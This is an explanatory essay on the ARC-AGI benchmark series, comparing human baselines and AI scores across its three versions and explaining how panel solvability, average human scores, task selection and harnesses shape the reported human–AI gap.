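# Human and AI scores on ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3, and what the gap between them says about setting a benchmark's difficulty

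## What the ARC-AGI tests ask and what a human–AI gap measures

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the series and released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In all three versions, ordinary people can solve the puzzles without training, while the AI systems available at release mostly could not. The launch gap, the difference between the stated human figure and the best AI score on release day, was therefore wide each time. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100 percent for people and 0.26 percent for frontier AI. AI developers closed each gap faster than the one before, and closed the ARC-AGI-3 gap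 within about six months.

### A grid task and a game

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both use coloured grids. Each task gives a few example pairs, typically two to five, of an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then gets a test input grid and has to draw its output.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives about as small an example as possible, with every grid two cells by two. In the first pair, the input has one blue cell at top left and the output is all blue. In the second, the input has one yellow cell at bottom left and the output is all yellow. The third pair does the same with pink. The test grid has one green cell at bottom right. The correct answer is four green cells, because the single colour fills the whole grid in every example. None of the examples used green or had the coloured input cell at bottom right, so copying an earlier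 output would give the wrong answer.

Real tasks are bigger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one where the solver has to crop the input to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. An answer counts only if its size and every cell are right.

The input format can determine whether a model scores above or below people. People look at coloured squares and paint their answer on a screen, while models normally get each grid as rows of digits and reply in digits. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format. At medium reasoning effort and without coding tools, o3 solved 77 percent of the puzzles when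 they were given as digits and 6 percent when they were given as pictures. People, working from pictures, solved 73 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with small games, which the foundation calls environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) specifies a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, at most, five action keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell. The games are turn-based, so nothing moves until the player does. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that shows the player how the game responds. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Players are not told the goal. For human players, the start screen of one preview game reads: "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal." Models get a barely longer prompt, which says that they are playing a game, should win it, and must reply with an action.

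Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, describes the public game ls20 as a pathfinding game in which the player has to match the colour, shape and rotation of a target and reach it before running out of energy. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, adds that stepping on a switch changes an icon on a distant part of the display, and puts the human baseline for the opening level at roughly ten moves. That is not many moves for working out the rules, but people bring a lot of prior knowledge to the game without noticing. When Sawtell-Rickson tried to write a program that plays it, about 80 percent of the code went into reading the picture. It had been obvious to him that a row of small purple dots showed how many moves remained, but he had to spell this out for the program.

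### Why puzzles and not exams

Both formats follow from a definition in Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* still uses. Under this definition, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, relative to what it knew beforehand, how much relevant experience it has had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new tasks. Skill alone is not an adequate measure, because developers can increase it with built-in knowledge or enough training data. If a program plays superb Go after an enormous amount of practice, its skill doesn't show how it would cope with a game it had never met, which is what matters to Chollet.

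Comparing the efficiency of a person and a machine is fair only if both start with about the same knowledge. The designers therefore restrict the puzzles to what psychologists, following Elizabeth Spelke, call Core Knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early with hardly any teaching. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation lists objects that persist and collide, basic geometry (symmetry, inside and outside), simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and agents that pursue goals. The grid puzzles also use elementary counting. The games cannot include letters, numerals, pictures of keys or flowers, or the convention that green means "go".

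Most other AI tests, by contrast, use tasks that are hard for people. In a passage from the ARC-AGI-2 launch that Willison (2025) reposted, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, complained that other benchmarks all test superhuman abilities or "PhD++" skills. On a graduate-level chemistry exam, for example, nearly everyone fails, a model trained on the textbooks may pass, and a model that misses a question may only lack a fact. A missing fact is an unlikely explanation when a model fails to see that one green cell should become four. The case for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI is that a failure on them should point to a problem that more knowledge wouldn't fix.

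Removing the need for knowledge of chemistry doesn't isolate learning ability, because a solver can still be good or bad at the particular kind of puzzle that remains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that Chollet's whole approach risks tying general intelligence so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle that the tests measure aptitude for that class. Practice on similar puzzles also counts as experience in Chollet's sense, and a score alone doesn't show how much of it a solver has had.

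### Three meanings of a human score

The human score needs to be interpreted as carefully as the AI score, because "human performance" refers to three different figures.

Panel solvability is the share of tasks that at least a set number of tested people solved. The average human score is what a typical tested person gets on the tasks they attempt. Efficiency relative to a chosen player compares the number of moves a solver used with the number that player needed.

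Suppose ten people each try the same ten puzzles. The first person solves puzzles 1 to 5, the second solves 2 to 6, and so on, wrapping round at the end, so that the tenth solves puzzle 10 and puzzles 1 to 4. Each person solves five puzzles, so the average human score is 50 percent. Each puzzle has five solvers, so panel solvability is 100 percent. An AI system that solves seven of the puzzles scores 30 points below panel solvability but 20 points above every person on the panel.

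The two figures can differ by much more than that. If n people try each task and the rule requires k solvers, 100 percent solvability guarantees an average of only k/n. With two solvers out of ten, which is roughly the rule for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the average could be as low as 20 percent. Testing more people also raises solvability, even if they are no better at the tasks. If each person independently has a 50 percent chance of solving each task, two people will leave about a quarter of the tasks unsolved, and ten people will leave about one in a thousand. Once the designers remove every task that misses the threshold, solvability is 100 percent by construction.

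Real data closely resemble the toy case. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 to online workers, with about ten workers per task. On the first attempt, the average score was 47.8 percent, but 95.8 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The workers varied more than the ten imaginary people. With three attempts allowed, about a third solved every task they tried (usually five) and about a sixth solved none, so an average like this doesn't describe a typical individual very well.

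Pooling raises machine scores too. In the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20 percent of the hidden tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that 49 percent were solved by at least one team. It would be misleading to call 49 percent the score of AI in 2020, yet the official leaderboard lists a pooled human score beside the scores of single systems. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reproduces the human row as it stood in February 2026: "Human Panel", 100 percent, with a comment that at least two humans out of some 400 had solved each task. The 400 is also misleading, because it is roughly the number of people in the whole study, while according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each task.

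ARC-AGI-3 measures an AI system's efficiency relative to a chosen human player. Suppose ten people play a level and five finish it, in 8, 10, 12, 20 and 40 moves. The foundation ranks the finishers and uses the third one's 12 moves as the action baseline for that level. The five people who didn't finish don't affect the baseline. An AI system then gets a score called RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency), which combines the levels it completed with its moves relative to these baselines. The person who needed 40 moves would score badly on this measure, despite finishing a level that half the group did not. A score of 100 percent means playing about as efficiently as a typical finisher, which is considerably better than how a typical player does when non-finishers are counted.

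### Attempts, hidden tasks and harnesses

For the grid tasks, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* scores both people and machines by pass@2, which counts a task as solved if either of two attempts is right. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, the second attempt raised the average score from 47.8 to 60.2 percent, though participants learned after the first attempt whether they had been right.

Each version also comes in several sets, because a puzzle that a model has seen in training no longer tests learning. Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private tasks go only to models that the foundation tests through an outside interface, so the puzzles do reach the companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep any data, but concedes that some leakage over time is possible. The annual competition uses the fully private tasks, and entries run offline. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 evaluation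 tasks in each set, and ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 in each of the hidden sets. A public score can mean little. For example, the foundation itself released a program that gets 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves.

Comparing scores across sets requires difficulty calibration. This means using test results from people, and sometimes from machines, to choose and sort tasks so that a score has a known meaning. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation expects scores on the three evaluation sets to agree within one percentage point. For ARC-AGI-3, its statements conflict. In the April 2026 paper, it described the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private set. The earlier judgement may have been based on design intentions and the later one on results, but the foundation gives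 no reason for the change in the policy.

ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and passes on its moves. Harnesses played little part in the grid tasks. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. When the screen was given as raw integers, the model used between 200 and 300 moves and never finished. It finished in 12 to 24 moves with a rendered image, and in 6, fewer than the human baseline, when it also had a structural description and could write code. This was a single trial on a level that is easy by design, so it can't settle how much of the overall gap came from the harness, but it shows that a model can fail a level for reasons that have little to do with its ability to plan.

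At the other end of the scale, a test is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated. Chollet and colleagues similarly complain that ARC-AGI-1 was too easy to measure the full range of human ability, since the most able people could solve over 97 percent of it without much effort.

The headline scores of March 2026, 100 percent for people and 0.26 percent for AI, measure different things. The human score measures whether a panel could solve the tasks, while the AI score measures efficiency relative to a chosen player. The two would have differed even if the AI had played exactly like the average tester. The designers also looked for tasks on which current systems fail, so some gap was bound to appear. The gap may therefore reflect how far machines are from learning as people do, or how well the designers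 found tasks that this year's machines, in this year's harness, do badly.

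## 2019 to 2024: ARC-AGI-1, whose human scores were measured after the fact

ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019 with 1,000 tasks and very little evidence of how well people did on them. Chollet published 400 training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks, and kept another 200 hidden. To check that people could solve them, he relied on three people with high IQs who did not confer. Each task was solved by at least one of them. He expected a typical person to solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice, and hoped to collect proper human data later. In 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that, to her knowledge, nobody had tested that expectation.

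### Where the early human scores came from

Chollet and colleagues report that two people tried the private tasks and scored 97 and 98 percent, the highest early figures. Between them they solved every task, which is decent evidence that the tasks have answers people can find. Their scores are very weak evidence of how the average person would do, since two people are too few for an average and both did far better than the online workers whom psychologists tested later.

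The average that most people quoted until 2024 comes from the first behavioural study of the puzzles. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested 95 workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs. Each worker got ten tasks from a pool of 40, with three attempts per task, and learned after each attempt whether the answer was right. The average score was 83.8 percent. At least one person solved each task, though only 38.1 percent of those who tried the hardest one succeeded. The 83.8 percent average applies only to fairly small puzzles from the training set, the easier half of the public tasks. The researchers left out any task with more than one test grid or an output larger than 15 by 15 cells.

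In June 2024, Knoop and Chollet launched the ARC Prize competition, with a grand prize for a program that scored 85 percent on the private tasks. At launch they said 85 percent was average human performance on the public evaluation set. ARC Prize (2024) withdrew this claim a day later, after a reader pointed out that the published studies had covered only the training tasks. The organisers kept the target but called it "somewhat arbitrary". They had considered 95 to 100 percent, and chose 85 because of the existing literature and because it was high enough to count as solving the benchmark while allowing for flaws in the tasks. The target for programs on 100 hard tasks was therefore based partly on a score that people got on 40 easy ones.

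Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also wrote in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) that the public evaluation tasks had no human baseline. He guessed that typical online workers would score about 70 percent.

### 1,729 online workers

His guess turned out slightly high. Later in 2024, LeGris and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind the 2021 study, published results for all 800 public tasks. They recruited 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers, 783 for the training tasks and 946 for the evaluation tasks. On average, 11.8 people tried each training task and 10.3 tried each evaluation task. Workers first had to solve a tutorial puzzle and pass a quiz about the instructions. Most then got five random tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit per task. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described its rule adequately.

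| Attempts allowed | Training: average score | Training: solved by at least one person | Evaluation: average score | Evaluation: solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 96.8% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 98.5% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Each set had five tasks that nobody solved. LeGris and colleagues don't conclude that these are impossible, since only about ten people tried each one. More than 90 percent of the tasks were solved by at least three people, but only 22 of the 400 evaluation tasks were solved by everyone who tried them. ARC Prize's launch announcement had described the puzzles as easy for humans, even for children, which is hard to reconcile with an average score of 64 percent after three attempts.

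It is unclear how much of that average reflects ability, because the way workers were recruited and paid could have biased it in either direction. The pay was nearly flat, so workers lost little by giving up on a hard puzzle, which would lower the average. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that the averages show how paid workers on this site typically do at this rate, and that better incentives or a broader sample might give different results. Dropouts probably raised the average, if the people who left were the ones doing badly. On the evaluation tasks, 242 of the 946 workers quit before the end, leaving 13.3 percent of the expected data missing. Counting every missing answer as a failure lowers the average to 55.9 percent, and counting every one as a success raises it to 68.9 percent. The researchers consider both assumptions unrealistic, but the range is a fair indication of how uncertain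 the average is. Low effort affects panel solvability less, since one motivated person per task is enough.

The number of attempts matters even more when comparing people with machines. A second attempt raised people's score on the evaluation tasks by 12.4 points. It raised the score of Greenblatt's program, then one of the best systems built on a language model, by only 3.5 points, from 38.5 to 42.0 percent. The human lead was therefore 9.3 points with one attempt and 18.2 points with two. People may have gained more partly because they got feedback between attempts, while the program chose both answers at once.

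LeGris and colleagues also compared people and the program task by task, allowing two attempts each. They counted a task as solved by people if at least one of the roughly ten who tried it succeeded. In the evaluation set, people solved 225 tasks that the program did not, the program solved 2 that people did not, and neither solved 7.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that an average worker solves 77 percent of the public evaluation tasks. The study's figure for those tasks is 64.2 percent, and 77 percent is close to its figure for the training tasks.

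The reported times also differ. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task, while workers in the large study averaged 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on training tasks and 6 minutes 39 seconds on evaluation tasks. These figures may measure different things. In the 2021 study, people took an average of 36 seconds to make their first move and a little over three minutes to finish, and they presumably spent much of the remaining time drawing the answer. Still, the studies with published data found times much longer than 30 seconds, which matters when that figure is used to show how easy the first version was.

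### From 20 percent to 55

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. A competitor known as icecuber won by solving 20 percent of the hidden tasks (some accounts give 21). His program searched through combinations of hand-written operations, such as moving an object or counting cells, for one that reproduced all of a task's examples. For the small puzzle in which one coloured cell has to fill the grid, a program of this kind tries single operations, then pairs, until it finds one that turns every example input into its output, and then applies the same steps to the test grid. This can work without any insight into the puzzle, as long as the right operations are on the list and the combination is short.

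Progress over the next three years was slow. Combining the two best programs from 2020 gave 31 percent, which *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) still listed as the highest score to date. Language models given the tasks as text scored 10 to 12 percent on the subsets researchers tried. According to ARC Prize, a 2022 contest drew 118 teams and a 2023 contest more than 265, and the joint winners in 2023 reached 30 percent. Chollet and colleagues point out that developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 over roughly the same period. ARC Prize (2024) declared that "AGI progress has stalled" when it announced its competition that June, at which point the record was 34 percent.

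Greenblatt published his result within about a week. He had GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, write about 8,000 Python programs for each task. His software ran them on the examples, had the model revise the most promising ones, and took a vote among those that got every example right. This method solved 50 percent of the tasks when tested on 100 of the public evaluation tasks, with three answers allowed per task.

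Greenblatt initially presented this as a big improvement on 34 percent, but the 34 percent was a score on the private tasks. Chollet replied that single systems had already reached 54 percent on the public evaluation tasks, and a combination of systems had reached about 60 percent. A competitor's notes, titled *State of the art*, reproduce his reply. Greenblatt added a correction to his post. The episode illustrates how easily people who knew the benchmark well could mix up its sets.

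Test-time training was the winning approach in 2024. A conventional model's weights are fixed by the time it sees a puzzle. With test-time training, the system generates many variations of the puzzle's examples and adjusts the model's weights on them before answering. In the colour-filling puzzle, it might train on versions with other colours and other starting corners. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) measured how much this helps a model that draws its answers directly instead of writing programs. Of the tasks that a program-writing model could solve, such a model had previously solved 42.2 percent, and the paper's method raised this to 73.5 percent. The paper's full system scored 47.5 percent on the semi-private tasks.

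MindsAI, one of the 2023 winners, used a similar technique and raised its score from 34 to 43 percent by the summer and to 55.5 percent by the end of the contest. The team did not publish its code, so the prize for the top score went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5 percent. Both teams' programs had to run within 12 hours on modest hardware with no internet access, which ruled out the big commercial models.

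### o3-preview and what it cost

OpenAI's o3-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, had no such limits. ARC Prize tested it in December 2024 and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model solved 75.7 percent of the 100 semi-private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much computation. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, it scored 82.8 and 91.5 percent in the same two settings.

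Estimates of what these runs cost vary by source and date. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) by a list price, which it has changed as OpenAI released comparable models. The smaller semi-private run used 33.5 million tokens. At $80 per million, the price ARC Prize adopted in December 2025, that run cost $2,680, or about $26 per task. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens and cost $456,000 at the same price, or $4,560 per task. Chollet and colleagues give higher estimates of $200 and $20,000 per task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, so the smaller run cost between 5 and 40 times as much as a person, and the larger one between 900 and 4,000 times as much.

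o3 also had more preparation than the online workers. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training tasks, or 300 puzzles, while the workers had seen one tutorial puzzle. ARC Prize did not have a version without that training to test, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped. For a few months, the best-known score on ARC-AGI-1 came from this version, which nobody could buy. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and at its medium setting it solved 53 percent of the semi-private tasks.

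ARC Prize nonetheless called the result a genuine breakthrough, which seems right. Earlier models in OpenAI's GPT series had risen from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024, and the smaller run was within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for its public leaderboard. The larger run still failed about 9 percent of the public evaluation tasks, many of which ARC Prize considered straightforward for people.

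### What the designers found wrong with the test

By then the designers had several complaints about their own benchmark, chiefly that it was vulnerable to brute-force search. The 2020 teams had together solved 49 percent of the private tasks, mostly with variants of the search described above. If a blind search can find the rule, the task doesn't require the efficient abstraction that the test is supposed to measure, and Chollet and colleagues concluded that this might be true of nearly half the private set. The pooled score is the right one to use here because a single successful search program is enough to show that a task is vulnerable. By December 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could reach 81 percent, though these no longer relied on search alone.

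It is less obvious whether Greenblatt's method counts as brute force. Mitchell thought it violated the spirit of the challenge. She compared it to chess computers, which examine vast numbers of positions, while a strong human player recognises the kind of position and needs little search. Greenblatt argued that choosing among some 6,000 programs works only if the model's guesses are already close to the right program, since 6,000 random Python programs would not solve the task. On his account, GPT-4o must be learning something from the examples, even if much less competently than a person.

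Both points seem correct, and we can't tell from a percentage alone how much of a score is due to each, though knowing the number of samples helps. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of samples added about 3 points, and estimated that his method would need around two million samples per task to reach 70 percent, far more guesses than a person needs. After the o3-preview test, ARC Prize required every reported score to include its cost.

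The sets also unintentionally differed in difficulty. Chollet reported that systems generally did 10 to 20 points worse on the private tasks than on the public evaluation tasks. He suspected both that public tasks had leaked into the models' training data and that the public set contained more easy puzzles, as he had created the private set last and had not matched the two. Human data could have separated these explanations, because a leak would help only the machines, but LeGris and colleagues could not test anyone on the private tasks. Their data do show that people do about 12 points worse on the public evaluation tasks than on the training tasks, and that grid size doesn't explain the difference.

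Reuse made the private set even less trustworthy. All four competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors had received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals very little about the tasks, but a team that keeps the changes that raise its score will gradually fit its program to those 100 tasks.

Chollet and colleagues also say they lacked reliable human data of their own for ARC-AGI-1. The outside studies differed in participants, pay and interface, and used only public tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested candidate tasks on people before release.

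### The gap against each human score

There are many human scores for ARC-AGI-1, so the gap between people and AI depends on which one is used. The table subtracts the AI score at the head of each column from each human score, so a negative number means the AI scored higher.

| Human score | 2020 winner (20%) | Best 2024 contest entry (55.5%) | o3-preview, 6 samples (75.7%) | o3-preview, 1,024 samples (87.5%) |
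|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two private-set testers combined: 100% | 80.0 | 44.5 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| Better of the two testers: 98% | 78.0 | 42.5 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Evaluation tasks that at least one worker solved, two attempts: 97.8% | 77.8 | 42.3 | 22.1 | 10.3 |
| Prize threshold: 85% | 65.0 | 29.5 | 9.3 | −2.5 |
| 2021 average, 40 training tasks: 83.8% | 63.8 | 28.3 | 8.1 | −3.7 |
| 2024 average, training tasks, three attempts: 76.2% | 56.2 | 20.7 | 0.5 | −11.3 |
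| 2024 average, evaluation tasks, three attempts: 64.2% | 44.2 | 8.7 | −11.5 | −23.3 |
| 2024 average, evaluation tasks, two attempts: 60.2% | 40.2 | 4.7 | −15.5 | −27.3 |

In 2020, people were ahead on every measure, by 40 to 80 points. At the end of 2024, the more expensive o3-preview run scored 12.5 points below the two testers combined and 27.3 points above the average online worker. Chollet and colleagues wrote that o3-preview had passed the "nominal human baseline" for the first time. Only the more expensive run did so if they meant the 85 percent threshold, but the cheaper run also passed easily if they meant the average worker's score on the evaluation tasks.

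Most of these subtractions also compare scores on different tasks, because the AI scores come from hidden tasks and the human averages from public ones. Johnson and colleagues ran the 2020 winner's program on the same 40 training tasks that they had given to people, and it solved 57.5 percent. The gap on identical tasks was 26.3 points, compared with 63.8 in the table. Some of the difference may be due to tuning, since the program's author could study the training tasks while writing it, but the training tasks were also easier, which probably explains part of it.

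The average worker scored 60.2 percent on the public evaluation tasks. In June 2024, Chollet said a combination of AI systems could score almost exactly the same, and ARC Prize described the benchmark that month as impossible for modern AI. By December, o3-preview had scored 82.8 and 91.5 percent on these tasks, well above the average worker but 15.0 and 6.3 points below what the workers could solve as a panel.

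No comparable average exists for the private tasks, which decided the prize. If people score 10 to 20 points lower on them than on the public evaluation tasks, as machines do, an average worker would get between 40 and 50 percent, and the best 2024 contest entry scored higher than that. If the private tasks are no harder for people, the average worker would beat that entry by about 5 points.

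## March 2025: ARC-AGI-2 and the rule that two people must solve each task

For ARC-AGI-2, the designers tested candidate puzzles on people before deciding which to keep. Chollet and colleagues had started work on this version in late 2021. They kept the coloured grids and the two attempts, but tried to make the tasks harder to solve by brute-force search. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) explained that the evaluation sets excluded every task that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved.

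Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks have a single rule, such as "objects fall down". ARC-AGI-2 tasks usually have several rules that interact. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. In another, the solver stacks shapes along one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side to use. In a third, the solver places objects one after another. Each position depends on the one before, so it is practically impossible to work out where the last object goes without placing all the others.

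### 407 people and 1,417 candidate tasks

Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 members of the public took part in 515 test sessions, most of them in San Diego. Up to 34 people at a time sat in a conference room, each working alone at a computer. They completed a short survey and a tutorial, then got candidate tasks in random order. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved.

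The designers had 1,417 candidate tasks, some new and some left over from earlier versions. This was far more than they needed, because they expected to reject many and testing extra tasks cost little. About two-thirds of the tasks had one test grid and the rest had two or more, for a total of 1,848. Participants made 13,405 attempts, of which 8,277, or 62 percent, were successful. Viewing a grid for more than five seconds counted as an attempt.

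The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and people who completed a task took 2.7 minutes on average. *ARC-AGI-3* later gave the average time for an ARC-AGI-2 task as about 300 seconds, nearly twice as long, without explaining the difference. The online workers in the study by LeGris and colleagues spent even longer on the evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which were supposedly easier.

ARC Prize's payment scheme may explain why people in San Diego worked so quickly. Someone who solved a task every 2.7 minutes would earn about $110 an hour on top of the attendance fee. A hard puzzle that took ten minutes paid the same $5 as an easy one, so participants who got stuck had a good reason to move on. The average human score therefore reflects how people perform when they are paid to work quickly, and they might well have solved more with an hour per puzzle.

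Some evidence suggests that people didn't just skip the hard puzzles at a glance, as a cruder version of this explanation would have it. The median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes, slightly less than the median for all attempts, so most people who failed must have tried for at least that long.

Chollet and colleagues also compared participants' scores with self-reported details, including occupation and experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles. They found no clear, statistically significant relationship with any of these, and took this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving and not specialised skills, as intended. But they give no effect sizes, and each person tried only about 33 test grids on average, which makes individual scores noisy. The study may therefore have missed a modest advantage among programmers.

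### Choosing and sorting the tasks

Chollet and colleagues describe the bar for keeping a task as "two people in two attempts or less". They rejected tasks that missed it as too challenging, and said these could one day form an "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme". The exact rule in their technical report is a little weaker, since a task passed if at least two people each solved one or more of its test grids. A task with two test grids would therefore pass if one person solved only the first and another solved only the second, even if nobody solved both.

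The finished test applies a stricter standard. According to ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the notes that accompany the task files, a person or an AI system must get every test grid right to solve a task. The difference can affect only the third of candidate tasks with more than one test grid, and it probably matters for few tasks, since most people who find the rule for one grid can presumably apply it to the next. Still, the 100 percent figure rests on a slightly easier criterion than the AI scores beside it.

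The designers then calibrated difficulty by calculating the share of people who had completely solved each remaining task. They put tasks that nearly everyone found easy into the public training set. That set has 1,000 tasks, including some from ARC-AGI-1 and some that were not tested on people. They divided 360 other tasks into the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that the average human success rate differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. They also compared tasks side by side and removed near-duplicates, meaning pairs that a single program could probably solve.

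This was an improvement on ARC-AGI-1, whose sets nobody had matched, but the match is less exact than one percentage point suggests. With around seven attempts per test grid, each set's average depends on about 900 attempts, and chance alone would typically move the difference between two such averages by about two points. A new group of testers would probably find somewhat larger differences between the sets.

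Sets that are equally hard for people may still differ in difficulty for AI models. The designers preferred to put new tasks in the hidden sets and left previously public tasks in the public set, so models may have seen those older tasks in training. Chollet and colleagues say they calibrated the sets using existing AI test results as well as human ones. That should help, but a model released later may have seen more of the public tasks than the models they used.

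### Where the 60 percent average comes from

ARC Prize's launch announcement gave two human scores for ARC-AGI-2: 100 percent for a "human panel" of at least two people, and an average of 60 percent. The selection rule guarantees the 100 percent, because a task was included only if at least two people had solved it. The 60 percent is more informative, but the announcement does not explain how ARC Prize calculated it, and later documents give other averages.

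Another estimate comes from *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed*, a December 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The post argued that the official leaderboard was misleading about human performance. It used a chart in the technical report that shows how many people solved each task, and estimated that the average human score was below 50 percent.

| Average human score | What it covers |
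|---|---|
| 60% | Semi-private evaluation tasks, in the launch announcement |
| 62% | All attempts on all candidate test grids, including those of rejected tasks |
| 66% | Public evaluation tasks, in the notes with the task files |
| 75% | Test grids of the final tasks, averaged by task |
| About 48% | Private evaluation tasks, in the LessWrong estimate |

The 75 percent figure seems to be the outlier. The LessWrong post suggests that it mostly reflects the easy training tasks, and the study's totals support this. According to the post, the chart shows more than 300 rejected tasks. If these received a proportional share of attempts, they account for about 2,800 of the 13,405 attempts and hardly any of the successes. Excluding them raises the overall success rate from 62 to about 75 percent. So the 75 percent figure probably covers every task that passed the two-solver rule, including those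 too easy for the evaluation sets, whereas AI scores come only from the evaluation sets.

What the 66 percent covers is less clear, because descriptions of it vary. The notes with the task files attach it to the public evaluation tasks. In the first version of the technical report, Chollet and colleagues described it as the share of attempted tasks that the average test-taker solved. The revised version of January 2026 describes it as the share of all attempted test grids that people solved. This last description is hard to reconcile with the 62 percent in the same document if it includes rejected tasks, and with the 75 percent if it leaves them out. The first description fits best, since people should do worse on the evaluation tasks than on all the tasks that passed.

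The scores still differ, at 60 percent on the semi-private set and 66 percent on the public set, when they are supposed to agree within a point. ARC Prize published the 60 percent figure in March and continued testing until May, so that figure may have been provisional.

The LessWrong estimate is probably too low. The post counted about 4.3 solvers per private task and divided by the nine or ten people who, according to Chollet and colleagues, had tried each task. That number matches their totals of 13,405 attempts and 1,417 tasks, which give 9.5 attempts per task, but this counts a person twice if they tried two test grids of the same task. Dividing the attempts by the 1,848 test grids instead gives 7.3 people per grid, and the chart appears to count solvers per grid too. If 4.3 of 7.3 people solved each grid, the average is 59 percent, almost exactly what ARC Prize announced. This assumes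 that the evaluation tasks had about as many testers as the rest, which may not be quite true. An average of 60 to 66 percent seems to fit the evidence best.

### How a hard task can pass by luck

Panel solvability and the average human score differ so much partly because two successes among ten people is a low bar. Suppose a share p of people can solve a task, and ten people chosen at random try it. The chance that none of them solves it is (1 − p)¹⁰. The chance that exactly one does is 10p(1 − p)⁹, because any one of the ten could be the solver while the other nine fail. The task passes in every other case, so its chance of passing is

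1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

The table gives the result for tasks of different difficulty. It also shows the chance with seven testers, which may be closer to the real number of testers, and the average success rate the designers would record for tasks that pass.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance of passing, 10 testers | Chance of passing, 7 testers | Recorded success rate if it passes, 10 testers |
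|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 15% | 23% |
| 20% | 62% | 42% | 28% |
| 30% | 85% | 67% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 94% | 50% |

A task that only one person in ten can solve has about a one in four chance of getting into the test. If it does, it will look easier than it is, because its testers were unusually able. The designers would record an average success rate of 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for a new group. Using the same people to choose the tasks and measure their difficulty therefore makes the average human score slightly too high. The effect is large for the hardest tasks and almost disappears for tasks that half the population can solve.

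The rule's strictness also depended on how many people happened to try each task, which ranged from two to ten. When only two people try a task, both have to solve it, so a task that half of people can solve passes only 25 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent when ten people try it.

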